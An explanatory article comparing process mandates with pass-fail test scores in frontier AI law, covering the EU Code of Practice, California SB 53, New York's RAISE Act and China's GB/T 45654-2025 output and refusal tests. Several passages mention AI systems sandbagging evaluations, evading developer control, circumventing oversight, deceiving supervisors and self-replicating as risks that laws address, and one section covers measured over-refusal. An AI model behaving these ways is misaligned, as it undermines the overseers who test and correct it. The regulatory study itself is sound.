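# Process mandates and pass-fail criteria in the law of frontier AI testing

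## Two ways for a law to require testing

Several governments now require companies to test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for danger, and they have written that requirement into law in two ways. Under the first, an official reviewing a model's release checks whether the company assessed the model's risks, chose safeguards, put them in place and recorded what it did and why. Under the second, the official checks whether the model reached the required score on the required test. A diligent company may pass the first check but fail the second because its model scored 88 when the rule requires 90, while a careless company may do the reverse with a score of 91.

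A *process mandate* is a legal duty to carry out and document certain steps (assess, decide, mitigate, report), without the state setting a required test result. A *pass-fail criterion* is a rule that specifies a test, a measure and the score a model must reach.

### Which models and which tests

Most of these laws apply to *frontier models*. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI systems as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so the models that qualify change as newer ones appear. A statute needs a criterion that a company's lawyers can check, and legislators have usually chosen the amount of computing power used to train the model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) helps explain this choice by noting that technical properties such as computing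 power and model size tend to be the only features that all the applications of such a model share. The paper counts this as a weakness, since neither property corresponds to any particular harmful use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists other possible criteria, including a model's results on tests of finding software vulnerabilities and its number of commercial users. The Chinese rules cover generative AI services for the public, whether or not the underlying model is near the frontier.

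"Testing" also covers more than one activity. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, such as assist a cyberattack. Testers want to know the most that a determined user could get out of the model, so they may give it tools, let it attempt a task many times and work around its refusals. This effort to bring out a model's full ability is called *elicitation*. An *output test* measures what share of a model's answers to a batch of prompts is acceptable. Output tests are one way to test what a model tends to do. Another is to measure how often it exceeds its instructions when it works on a task unsupervised.

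Suppose a chatbot declines all of 500 requests for help with a cyberattack. Its result on this output test is perfect, but the test doesn't show whether it could carry out the attack for a user who got past the refusals. A capability evaluation measures that skill, and a high score on it is a reason for more safeguards, whereas a high score on an output test is reassuring. The typical error in output testing is to use prompts unlike those that real users send. Capability evaluations typically go wrong when the testers try too little, which makes the model look weaker than it is.

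A state can choose the kind of test separately from the form of the law. It could set a maximum score on a capability evaluation, or order a company to run output tests without setting a pass mark. Currently, the Chinese pass mark applies to an output test, while the Western frontier laws mainly concern severe risks, for which developers rely heavily on capability evaluations. The two bodies of law therefore differ in both legal form and the kind of test involved, so some apparent disputes about legal form may be about what the test measures.

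### Three forms of regulation

The distinction is much older than AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether the state intervenes at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's activity.

A rule about the acting stage prescribes the means. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rule that all new cars carry a specific type of catalytic converter, the device that makes exhaust less toxic. The manufacturer complies by fitting the part. Schuett and colleagues illustrate the AI equivalent with a rule that would require developers to fine-tune their models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its later behaviour.

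A performance standard regulates the output. For example, the state limits a car's emissions and lets the manufacturer meet that limit by any lawful method. A pass-fail criterion for an AI model is a performance standard that specifies the measurement.

A process mandate for AI is management-based regulation, which concerns the planning stage. Food safety is a familiar example. Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to follow a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. As Coglianese and Lazer describe it, the plant must go through its whole production process, identify what could contaminate the food at each stage, and find the points at which it can control the hazard. For each point it sets a limit (such as an oven temperature), decides how and how often to check it, and plans what to do when a check fails. It keeps records of all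 this. The department does not tell the plant which limits to choose.

The terminology is not settled. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) notes that management-based regulation is also called process-oriented, risk-based or enforced self-regulation, and that "performance-based" can cover broad principles as well as numerical targets. In that broad sense, the instruction "Be safe" is a performance standard, and Montgomery and colleagues report that one of them often heard it described at the US Federal Aviation Administration as the purest one. It is not a pass-fail criterion, because it specifies no test or score.

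Few real rules fit entirely into one category. Montgomery and colleagues treat prescribed means and performance standards as the ends of a spectrum. They cite an American court's example that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark differs little in practice from requiring the car to have lights. Schuett and colleagues describe another spectrum, from general principles ("AI systems should be safe and secure") to specific rules, and expect the right level of specificity to vary between requirements and over time. One of their specific rules would require developers to evaluate frontier systems for dangerous capabilities by following a set protocol. By the definitions above, this is still a process mandate, though a detailed one, because it prescribes the test but not the result a system must achieve.

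Whole statutes also mix types of requirement. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) classify the core requirement for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act, a continuous process of risk management, as management-based. They also point out that the Act bans some practices outright and sets a standard for the statistical properties of certain training data.

### The parts of a pass-fail criterion

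Following the economist David Hemenway, Montgomery and colleagues divide any performance standard into a requirement (the quality the rule is meant to secure), a criterion (the number) and a test (the way to find out whether the firm meets it). The test for car exhaust uses instruments, but the test for a model that answers questions in ordinary language has several parts, and someone has to decide each of them.

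| Part | What someone must decide | Who may decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Which questions or tasks the model receives | The state, or the developer within limits that the state sets |
| Sampling | How many items to draw, how to draw them, and how many answers to collect | The state may write the rule and leave the drawing to the developer |
| Scorer | Which person, program or other model marks the answers, and by what instructions | The state, the developer or an outside laboratory |
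| Measure | Which number to compute from the marks, such as the share of acceptable answers | The state |
| Threshold | What value of that number is enough | The state |
| Consequence | What follows from a failure: a retest, a fine, a refusal of permission to release | The state |

The Chinese standard is an example of such a division of labour. In the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the state sets the measure and the threshold. The share of sampled outputs that contain none of 31 listed risks, called the *qualified rate*, must be at least 90 percent. The service provider builds the *question bank*, the collection of test prompts, subject to minimum requirements on its size, coverage and updating. The provider must also establish the procedures for recognising each risk in an answer. The meaning of the qualified rate therefore depends in large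 part on choices made by the company under test.

A law that leaves less to the company needs more detail. Montgomery and colleagues quote an account by Coglianese of the US limits on nitrogen oxides from engines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted manufacturers to choose how to cut emissions, and to make the limits enforceable it added layer upon layer of instructions on how to run the test. Refining the instructions took decades, and manufacturers now employ teams of engineers to follow them.

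If the state lets companies choose the threshold, it changes the design of the law. Meat plants must act when they exceed numerical limits, but the regulation is still management-based because each plant chooses its own limits. Similarly, an AI developer that promises not to release a model scoring above a certain level on a test of its own choosing has set itself an *acceptance criterion*, a rule for judging whether a risk or a test result is good enough to proceed. A law that requires the developer to have such a rule and follow it is a process mandate, even if the rule is numerical.

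A state can also use a score to decide which developers a law covers, instead of whether a model passes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that a law could use evaluation results this way when it aims to discourage misuse of particular capabilities. A developer whose model scored high would then have legal duties but could still sell the model.

### The parts of a process mandate

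Every process mandate has to name its steps. The state normally names them in general terms, and the developer fills in the content. For AI, Coglianese and Crum have in mind documenting a system's uses and goals and searching thoroughly for possible failures and harms, within a repeating cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting. A regulator could add particular practices such as red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses. The state must also decide how much to require. Coglianese and Lazer distinguish a duty to plan, a duty to carry out whatever plan the firm makes, and a duty to do both. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, but does not require them to follow it. Coglianese and Lazer also regard a duty to disclose information as an elementary process mandate if its purpose is to make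 managers attend to a risk.

The quality standard sets how well the developer must perform each step. If a law requires a risk assessment, for example, someone must still decide whether two pages are enough. The state can specify the standard in detail, refer to an outside technical standard, or use a general word such as "adequate" and leave its meaning to be argued over later. It can also let the developer write most of the standard. AI developers usually do this in a *framework*, their own written policy on how they assess severe risks and what they do when those risks rise. Many frameworks define *risk tiers*, levels of model capability that trigger stated safeguards. Coglianese and Lazer regard the ambiguity over what counts as good management as a persistent difficulty of this form of regulation, and as one reason it ties public and private bodies together more closely than the other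 forms do.

Someone must judge the result, and the older regimes differ widely on who does. Meat plants can put their plans into effect without approval, but federal inspectors may later read the plans and records and take their own samples. In Massachusetts, a state-authorised planner certifies each toxics plan. The EPA requires accident plans from firms that handle dangerous chemicals. It can inspect those firms without notice, and it has experimented with private auditors, including engineers who work for insurers. The state chooses the judge, and in principle it could let the developer be the only judge of its own work.

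What counts as a breach is also for the state to say, and the possibilities are far apart:

- The developer skipped a step or has no document to show for it.
- It took the step, but badly.
- It wrote a sound plan and then ignored it.
- Something went wrong that the plan was supposed to prevent.

A law can mandate a process and also hold a firm liable for the outcome. A meat plant, for example, breaks the rules if its plan doesn't meet the government's requirements, and also if it ships contaminated food. The EPA's inspectors check both that a firm's plan meets the regulation and that the firm has followed it. But a Massachusetts firm that doesn't carry out its toxics plan hasn't broken the law. Where departing from its own plan is a breach, a firm writes part of the law that binds it, so it can reduce its legal obligations by promising less.

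### Which jurisdictions use which form

The European Union relies mostly on process mandates for frontier models. The AI Act, as Schuett and colleagues summarise it, obliges providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk* (the Union's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models) to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents. The laws of California, New York and Illinois are also mainly process mandates. China combines many process duties with the pass-fail criterion already described. That criterion is in a recommended national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation. The standard supports *filing*, the procedure by which a provider submits a public generative AI service to the authorities together with its safety assessment. The United Kingdom has no statute that requires the testing of frontier models, although its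 government set up a public body, now the AI Security Institute, to work on their safety.

The dispute over the two designs concerns what compliance guarantees about the model the public gets, how a developer can satisfy the rule without making the model any safer, and what happens to the rule when the science of testing changes faster than legislators can amend it.

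## What European and American laws require

### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's testing duties for the most capable models come from Article 55 of the AI Act. The article, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, places four duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

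- The provider must evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, such as red-teaming.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, including their sources.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.
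- It must give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity.

Article 55 sets no score for any of this, and no level to which a provider must reduce the risks. The Act does use a number to decide which models the duties cover. It presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The experts who led the drafting of the safety part of the EU's code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years and urge the Commission to update it.

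A pass mark could still enter EU law without an amendment to the Act. Article 55 provides for harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission requests. If a provider complies with one, the authorities presume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Such a standard might fix tests and scores, or it might describe only good practice. Until one exists, providers may rely on a code of practice. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

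### The status of the Code of Practice

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it over several rounds, with comments from companies and civil society. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the duties in Article 55. That same month, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

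The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool, which the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list, so it would have to demonstrate compliance by other means for any model with systemic risk.

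A signatory gets a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, but no immunity. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states among its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Commission could therefore accept that a company had followed every measure and still find that it fell short of Article 55. A harmonised standard would protect the company better because it carries a presumption of conformity.

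### One model's path through the Code

Suppose a signatory is training a model that is much better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any it has sold. It needs a Safety and Security Framework well before release. Measure 1.1, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, requires the framework to describe and justify the company's acceptance criteria, including its risk tiers, and to outline the safeguards for each tier. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached, specify when during development it will run quick evaluations, and disclose whether governments or other outside actors influence its decision to proceed. It must approve the framework internally at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

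The company must assess the risk of hacking, because cyber offence is one of four systemic risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess. The other three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The company must also search for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. One scenario for this model might be that a criminal gang of modest skill uses it to break into hospital networks.

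Measure 3.2 of the *Safety & Security Chapter* then requires the company to test the model with evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. The company may choose among methods such as question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming and studies of how much the model improves a person's performance. It must also include open-ended testing, which looks for behaviour nobody predicted.

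Appendix 3 requires results to be accurate within the test setting, informative about the model's behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Testers must elicit the model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could, so in the example they need tools and prompting skill that match the gang's. They must also reduce the chance of *sandbagging*, when a model performs below its real ability during a test. The company must give them suitable access to a version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. Under the appendix, 20 business days or more is appropriate for most risks and methods.

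Independent external evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The company can proceed without them if it searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account. It can also proceed without them if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin, on benchmarks of general ability and of the ability relevant to the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The reference may be a model that went on the market before the Code existed, if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.

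This comparison is the closest thing in the Code to a test score with consequences set in advance. But the company chooses the benchmarks, and a model that scores too high only loses the exemption. The hacking model in the example would lose it for cyber offence and go through the full process.

Once the company has the results, it estimates the probability and severity of the harm under Measure 3.4. It may express the estimate in numbers, such as a range of probabilities alongside a range of damage in euros, or in words alone. The Code's examples of acceptable estimates include a risk score of "moderate" or "critical" and a matrix entry that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact.

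Measure 4.1 introduces thresholds, which the company sets. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other risk, the company may use a different acceptance criterion if tiers are unsuitable. It must then describe how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justify that this use keeps the risk acceptable.

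In the example, the company might write that its second cyber tier begins when a model, working alone, breaks into a simulated corporate network in half of its attempts. A competitor could set the threshold at 20 or 80 percent, or build an easier network. All of these criteria are measurable, and the Code does not prescribe one, so each company has to defend its own to the AI Office.

When the company applies its criteria, it must add an "appropriate" safety margin that allows for three uncertainties: the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may not have brought out its full ability, and users may get around the safeguards. If the model broke into the network in 42 percent of attempts, a company with a margin of ten percentage points would treat the 50 percent tier as reached. But the Code does not set the size of the margin, or even require the company to express it as a number.

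When a model reaches a tier, the company must have the safeguards it listed for that tier, such as offering the hacking functions only to vetted customers and monitoring what they do. Reaching the tier does not by itself stop the release. Appendix 3.3 requires the company to test how well the safeguards work, including against people who try to defeat them. The company must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The measurable tiers in Measure 4.1 inform that decision, but the Code leaves it to the company.

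Measure 4.2 strictly prohibits a company from going ahead with developing, selling or using a model unless the company itself has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the company can foresee that they soon won't be, then before going further it must hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

The AI Office sees that finding in the Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, how it reached the decision, and whether outside evaluators took part. The next measure requires all the relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The office can request more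 samples to check whether the testers scored the answers sensibly.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The company may submit it up to 15 business days later if the office considers the company to be acting in good faith and receives an interim version with the reasons. The Code gives the office a report to review but does not require the company to wait for approval. After the release, the company must update the report when something undermines the report's justification, and normally at least every six months if the model is among the company's most capable.

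The chapter sets many other numerical requirements. A company has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and normally cannot delay an outside evaluator's publication for more than 30 business days. These figures regulate the company's conduct and do not limit the model's capabilities.

### What the Commission can punish

The Code sets no fines, but Article 101 of the Act does. Under that article, as set out in the European Commission's *Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringed the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a provider that supplies misleading information or refuses to give the Commission access to a model for the Commission's own evaluation. When setting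 the amount, the Commission must take into account any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A lenient threshold therefore does not fully protect a company. If the company in the example had set its tier at 95 percent and declared everything below that acceptable, the Commission could run its own tests, reject the company's justification and argue that it had failed to assess and mitigate systemic risk as Article 55 requires. However, the Act sets no numerical limit that the Commission could cite in support.

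### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall on *large* frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

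The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. The definition applies only if the model also does one of three things in the incident: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

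A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The statute lists ten subjects for it:

- how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice;
- the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the mitigations it applies on the basis of those assessments;
- its review of the assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
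- its use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
- how and when it updates the framework;
- how it secures unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to copy the model;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- its internal governance;
- how it manages risks from its own internal use of its models, including a model that circumvents oversight.

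The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, but the statute sets few standards for the approach itself. It refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", which may have several tiers. It does not require that the thresholds be measurable, that they include a safety margin, or that the developer justify the resulting risk as acceptable. It also has no counterpart to Measure 4.2, under which a signatory may proceed only after finding the risk acceptable. In California, the company with the hacking model could apparently comply with a framework under which a senior committee reviews any model above the 50 percent line and decides case by case.

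The developer must still do what it promises. SB 53 names four kinds of breach by a large developer: failing to publish or send a required document that meets the law's terms, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with its own framework. A company that promised never to release a model above the threshold without an outside test would be in breach if it skipped the test. If it had promised only a committee review, the same release would be lawful under SB 53. The developer can also change its promise without anyone's consent, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

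SB 53 does not list releasing a model that turns out to be dangerous, or causing a catastrophe, as a breach. If a catastrophe occurs, the developer must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Other laws may still apply to the harm, since SB 53 does not replace existing duties.

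Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is one million dollars per violation. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion dollars, the maximum European penalty would be 600 million dollars.

To enforce SB 53, the Attorney General also needs to find out about breaches. Before or when it deploys a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party involvement. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. It must also send summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. The statute protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public.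 That protection may matter a good deal for enforcement, because SB 53 provides for no routine inspections and outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had followed its framework.

### New York's RAISE Act and its lost ban

New York's legislature initially went further. In June 2025 it passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as RAISE, which required large developers to write, publish and implement a safety and security protocol. The bill also contained a rule about the model itself: a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A separate clause required appropriate safeguards to prevent such a risk.

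Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least a billion dollars of damage, that the developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. The ban could therefore have covered harm from a model that attacked hospitals by itself, but probably not harm from a gang that directed a model's hacking step by step, even if the damage ran into billions of dollars.

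This was the closest a US state came to an outcome rule for frontier models. A developer could have written an excellent protocol, followed it fully and still broken the law by deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The breach would have occurred at deployment, so the Attorney General could have acted before anyone was hurt. The penalty would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, and the Attorney General could also have sought an injunction.

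The New York bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it set no pass-fail criterion because it named no test or score. Developers had to describe in detail in their protocols how they would test for unreasonable risk, but they designed the procedure themselves. If the Attorney General disagreed with a developer's conclusion, a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant for a technology with almost no record of accidents on the scale the bill addressed. Measure 4.2 of the EU Code also makes release depend on the level of risk, but it relies on the company's own determination, while the New York ban would have applied regardless of what the company had determined.

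Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that it be amended as she had agreed with the legislature. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her statement that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement". The law firm Davis Polk explains that the amendments brought the Act more into line with California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

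The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed and replaced the whole article of the General Business Law that contained the ban. The new section 1421, which lists the developer's safety duties, omits both the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk and the duty to implement safeguards against such a risk. The legislature wrote in its statement of intent that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. California's law includes nearly the same sentence, but in both laws it explains the purpose and is not listed among the duties.

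The 2025 bill also had a purely procedural requirement, since removed, that developers record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing. The new section 1421 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, which would rarely be detailed enough for replication.

New York instead adopted a law much like SB 53. It uses the same revenue threshold of $500 million for large frontier developers, which must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework on the same ten subjects. As under SB 53, the developer defines the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It breaks the law if it fails to publish or follow the framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it.

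New York's final Act is a little stricter than California's. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It needs a state office's agreement to submit its summaries on internal use less often than every three months. That office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, and Pozza and colleagues note that the Act lets it make rules. It will enforce certain provisions against large developers, as Davis Polk reports, and the Attorney General will enforce others.

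The amendment widened parts of the definition of the risks. An incident now counts if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100 in the earlier bill, and the listed routes to harm now include a model evading control. The final Act requires developers to examine some dangers that the 2025 bill left out, but it drops the bill's ban on releasing models that posed too great a danger.

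### Illinois's SB 315 and the role of auditors

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, so an outsider will judge a developer's compliance even when nobody suspects a problem. In California, the developer assesses its own compliance unless the Attorney General intervenes.

A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits of their compliance with their own safety protocols. The requirement would have begun in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits and instead requires large developers to describe how they approach using third parties.

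What an audit can achieve depends on the standard the auditor applies. The EU Code requires each signatory to review its own framework at least once a year for adherence, meaning whether the company did what it wrote, and adequacy, meaning whether what it wrote is appropriate for the risks. The abandoned California draft would have had auditors check adherence. Such an auditor could discover that the company had released its hacking model without the safeguards it had promised for the 50 percent tier, but would have no grounds to object if the company had set the tier at 95 percent instead. To have auditors challenge the threshold, a state would need to give them a standard of adequacy, and neither SB 53 nor section 1421 of RAISE contains a numerical one.

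The table includes the repealed New York ban because it is the only one of these rules that would not have let developers use their own threshold to decide, even initially, whether a model passed.

| Law and main duty | Who sets the threshold | Who judges | What is a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risk | The developer, with a justification and a safety margin if it follows the Code | The developer first, then the Commission, with review by the Court of Justice | Intentional or negligent infringement of the Act, including refusal of access to the model |
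| California, SB 53: publish a framework and follow it | The developer | The Attorney General brings the case and a court decides | A missing or deficient document, a false statement, an unreported incident, or a departure from the framework |
| New York, RAISE as passed in 2025: do not deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk | The statute, in words and without a score | The Attorney General would have brought the case and a court decided | Deploying such a model, even after completing every required step |
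| New York, RAISE as amended in 2026: publish a framework and follow it | The developer | The new state office and the Attorney General, each for certain duties | No published framework, a departure from it, a false statement, or an unreported incident |
| Illinois, SB 315: annual independent audit from 2028 | No pass mark from the state | An independent auditor | Failure to have the audit |

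## What the Chinese standard requires

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets a score that a model must reach, unlike the European and American laws described so far. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it. The standard applies to companies that offer the public a service for generating text, images, audio or video, and is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

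The main text contains requirements for the training data, the model and the service built around it. Appendix A lists 31 risks, and Appendix B explains how to check whether a company complies.

### The risks in Appendix A

The 31 risks fall into five groups. The last column of the table gives the minimum number of questions a company should write about each risk for the output test.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
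|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of the state or separatism; promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or pornography; spreading false and harmful information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
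| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's physical or mental health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless content in services such as medical information, counselling or financial information | 20 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 850 concern the first two groups. The company must also build a library of keywords and a bank of questions for the model to refuse, but these need only cover those two groups. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, noticed the same pattern in a May 2024 draft and concluded in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that political censorship was the standard's bottom line.

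No item on the list specifically covers a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or write malware, deceives the people supervising it, or copies itself to another computer. An answer with instructions for making nerve gas might count as promoting terrorism or endangering other people's health, but a company could meet every minimum without writing any questions about weapons. The standard also doesn't require capability evaluations.

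An earlier document, on which the national standard draws heavily, did mention these dangers. TC260, the committee in charge of China's cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (TC260-003) in February 2024. Its general provisions instructed providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that may deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But the document set no test for deception or weapons, and its list of 31 risks was almost identical to the present one. The national standard therefore dropped a warning, not a test, when it left this instruction out.

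### The output test

Suppose a company is preparing a general-purpose chatbot that works in Chinese and English. It must first build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering both languages, every type of content the chatbot produces and all 31 risks. The minimums account for 1,130 of the questions, and the company decides how to distribute the rest. It must also write down how to recognise each risk in an answer and update the bank at least once a month.

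The company then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, puts them to the model and has people mark the answers. An answer qualifies if it contains none of the 31 risks. The company also draws at least 1,000 questions for an automated check, in which software marks the answers using keyword searches and machine-learning models that sort text into categories. The keyword library must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly.

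At least 90 percent of the answers must qualify in each check. A company that uses exactly 1,000 questions can have up to 100 bad answers in the manual check and 100 in the automated one. It can't average the two results, so a chatbot that scores 94 percent with human markers and 89 percent with software fails.

The score covers all the risks together. The standard sets no separate minimum for any of them, so a model can score well below 90 percent on one risk and still pass.

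The standard defines model-generated content as the model's original output, before any further processing, so a company cannot bring a weak model up to 90 percent by adding a filter that deletes bad answers before they reach users. The score also doesn't reflect the company's duties to screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal content, so users of the finished service may see fewer bad answers than the score implies.

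The questions don't have to be difficult. Bit Wise notes that the draft relied on simple questions and answers and required no red-teaming, and Appendix B of the final standard uses the same kind of test. A company may ask its chatbot 1,000 direct questions without trying to trick it. The main text suggests a bank of questions that can make the model produce risky answers, but as an example of a tool for improving the model during training.

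### The refusal tests

A chatbot that refused every question would probably do very well on the output test, since a refusal seldom contains a listed risk. It would also be useless, which the refusal tests would detect.

The company builds two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model must refuse, with at least 20 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. The second contains questions the model must answer. These must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 on each.

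The company draws at least 300 questions from each bank, and people check whether the model refused. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and at most 5 percent of those it should answer. With 300 questions from each bank, that allows at most 15 errors per sample.

The 5 percent limit applies to *over-refusal*, which means refusing questions the model should answer. The second bank covers subjects close to those that Chinese developers have most reason to avoid. A developer might want to block every question that mentions a politically sensitive region, but the chatbot would then refuse harmless questions about that region's rivers and festivals. The main text requires the model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously intended to produce illegal content, and to answer all others.

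A company with a specialised model can leave irrelevant subjects out of the second bank, but it must then put them in the first. A medical chatbot that doesn't discuss history, for example, has to refuse questions about history.

This test measures only whether the model answers, so a vague or false answer to a question about history would count as an answer. The standard also requires companies to use technical measures to make answers more accurate, but Appendix B sets no score for accuracy. An assessor checks the company's technical plans for such measures.

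### Limits on training data

The first numerical limits apply before the company has a model to test. Before it collects data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, it must examine a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it must not collect from that source. It must sample again after collection, and it must not train on data from any source that then exceeds 5 percent. "Illegal and unhealthy" refers mainly to 29 of the 31 risks, excluding the two that concern sensitive services.

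The company must next filter all the data from the sources that passed. Appendix B then gives two further limits:

- People check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must qualify.
- Software checks at least a tenth of the data of each type, and at least 98 percent must qualify.

A website whose text is 4.5 percent unacceptable is therefore acceptable as a source, but a dataset built only from such websites would probably fail unless the filter removed much of the unacceptable text.

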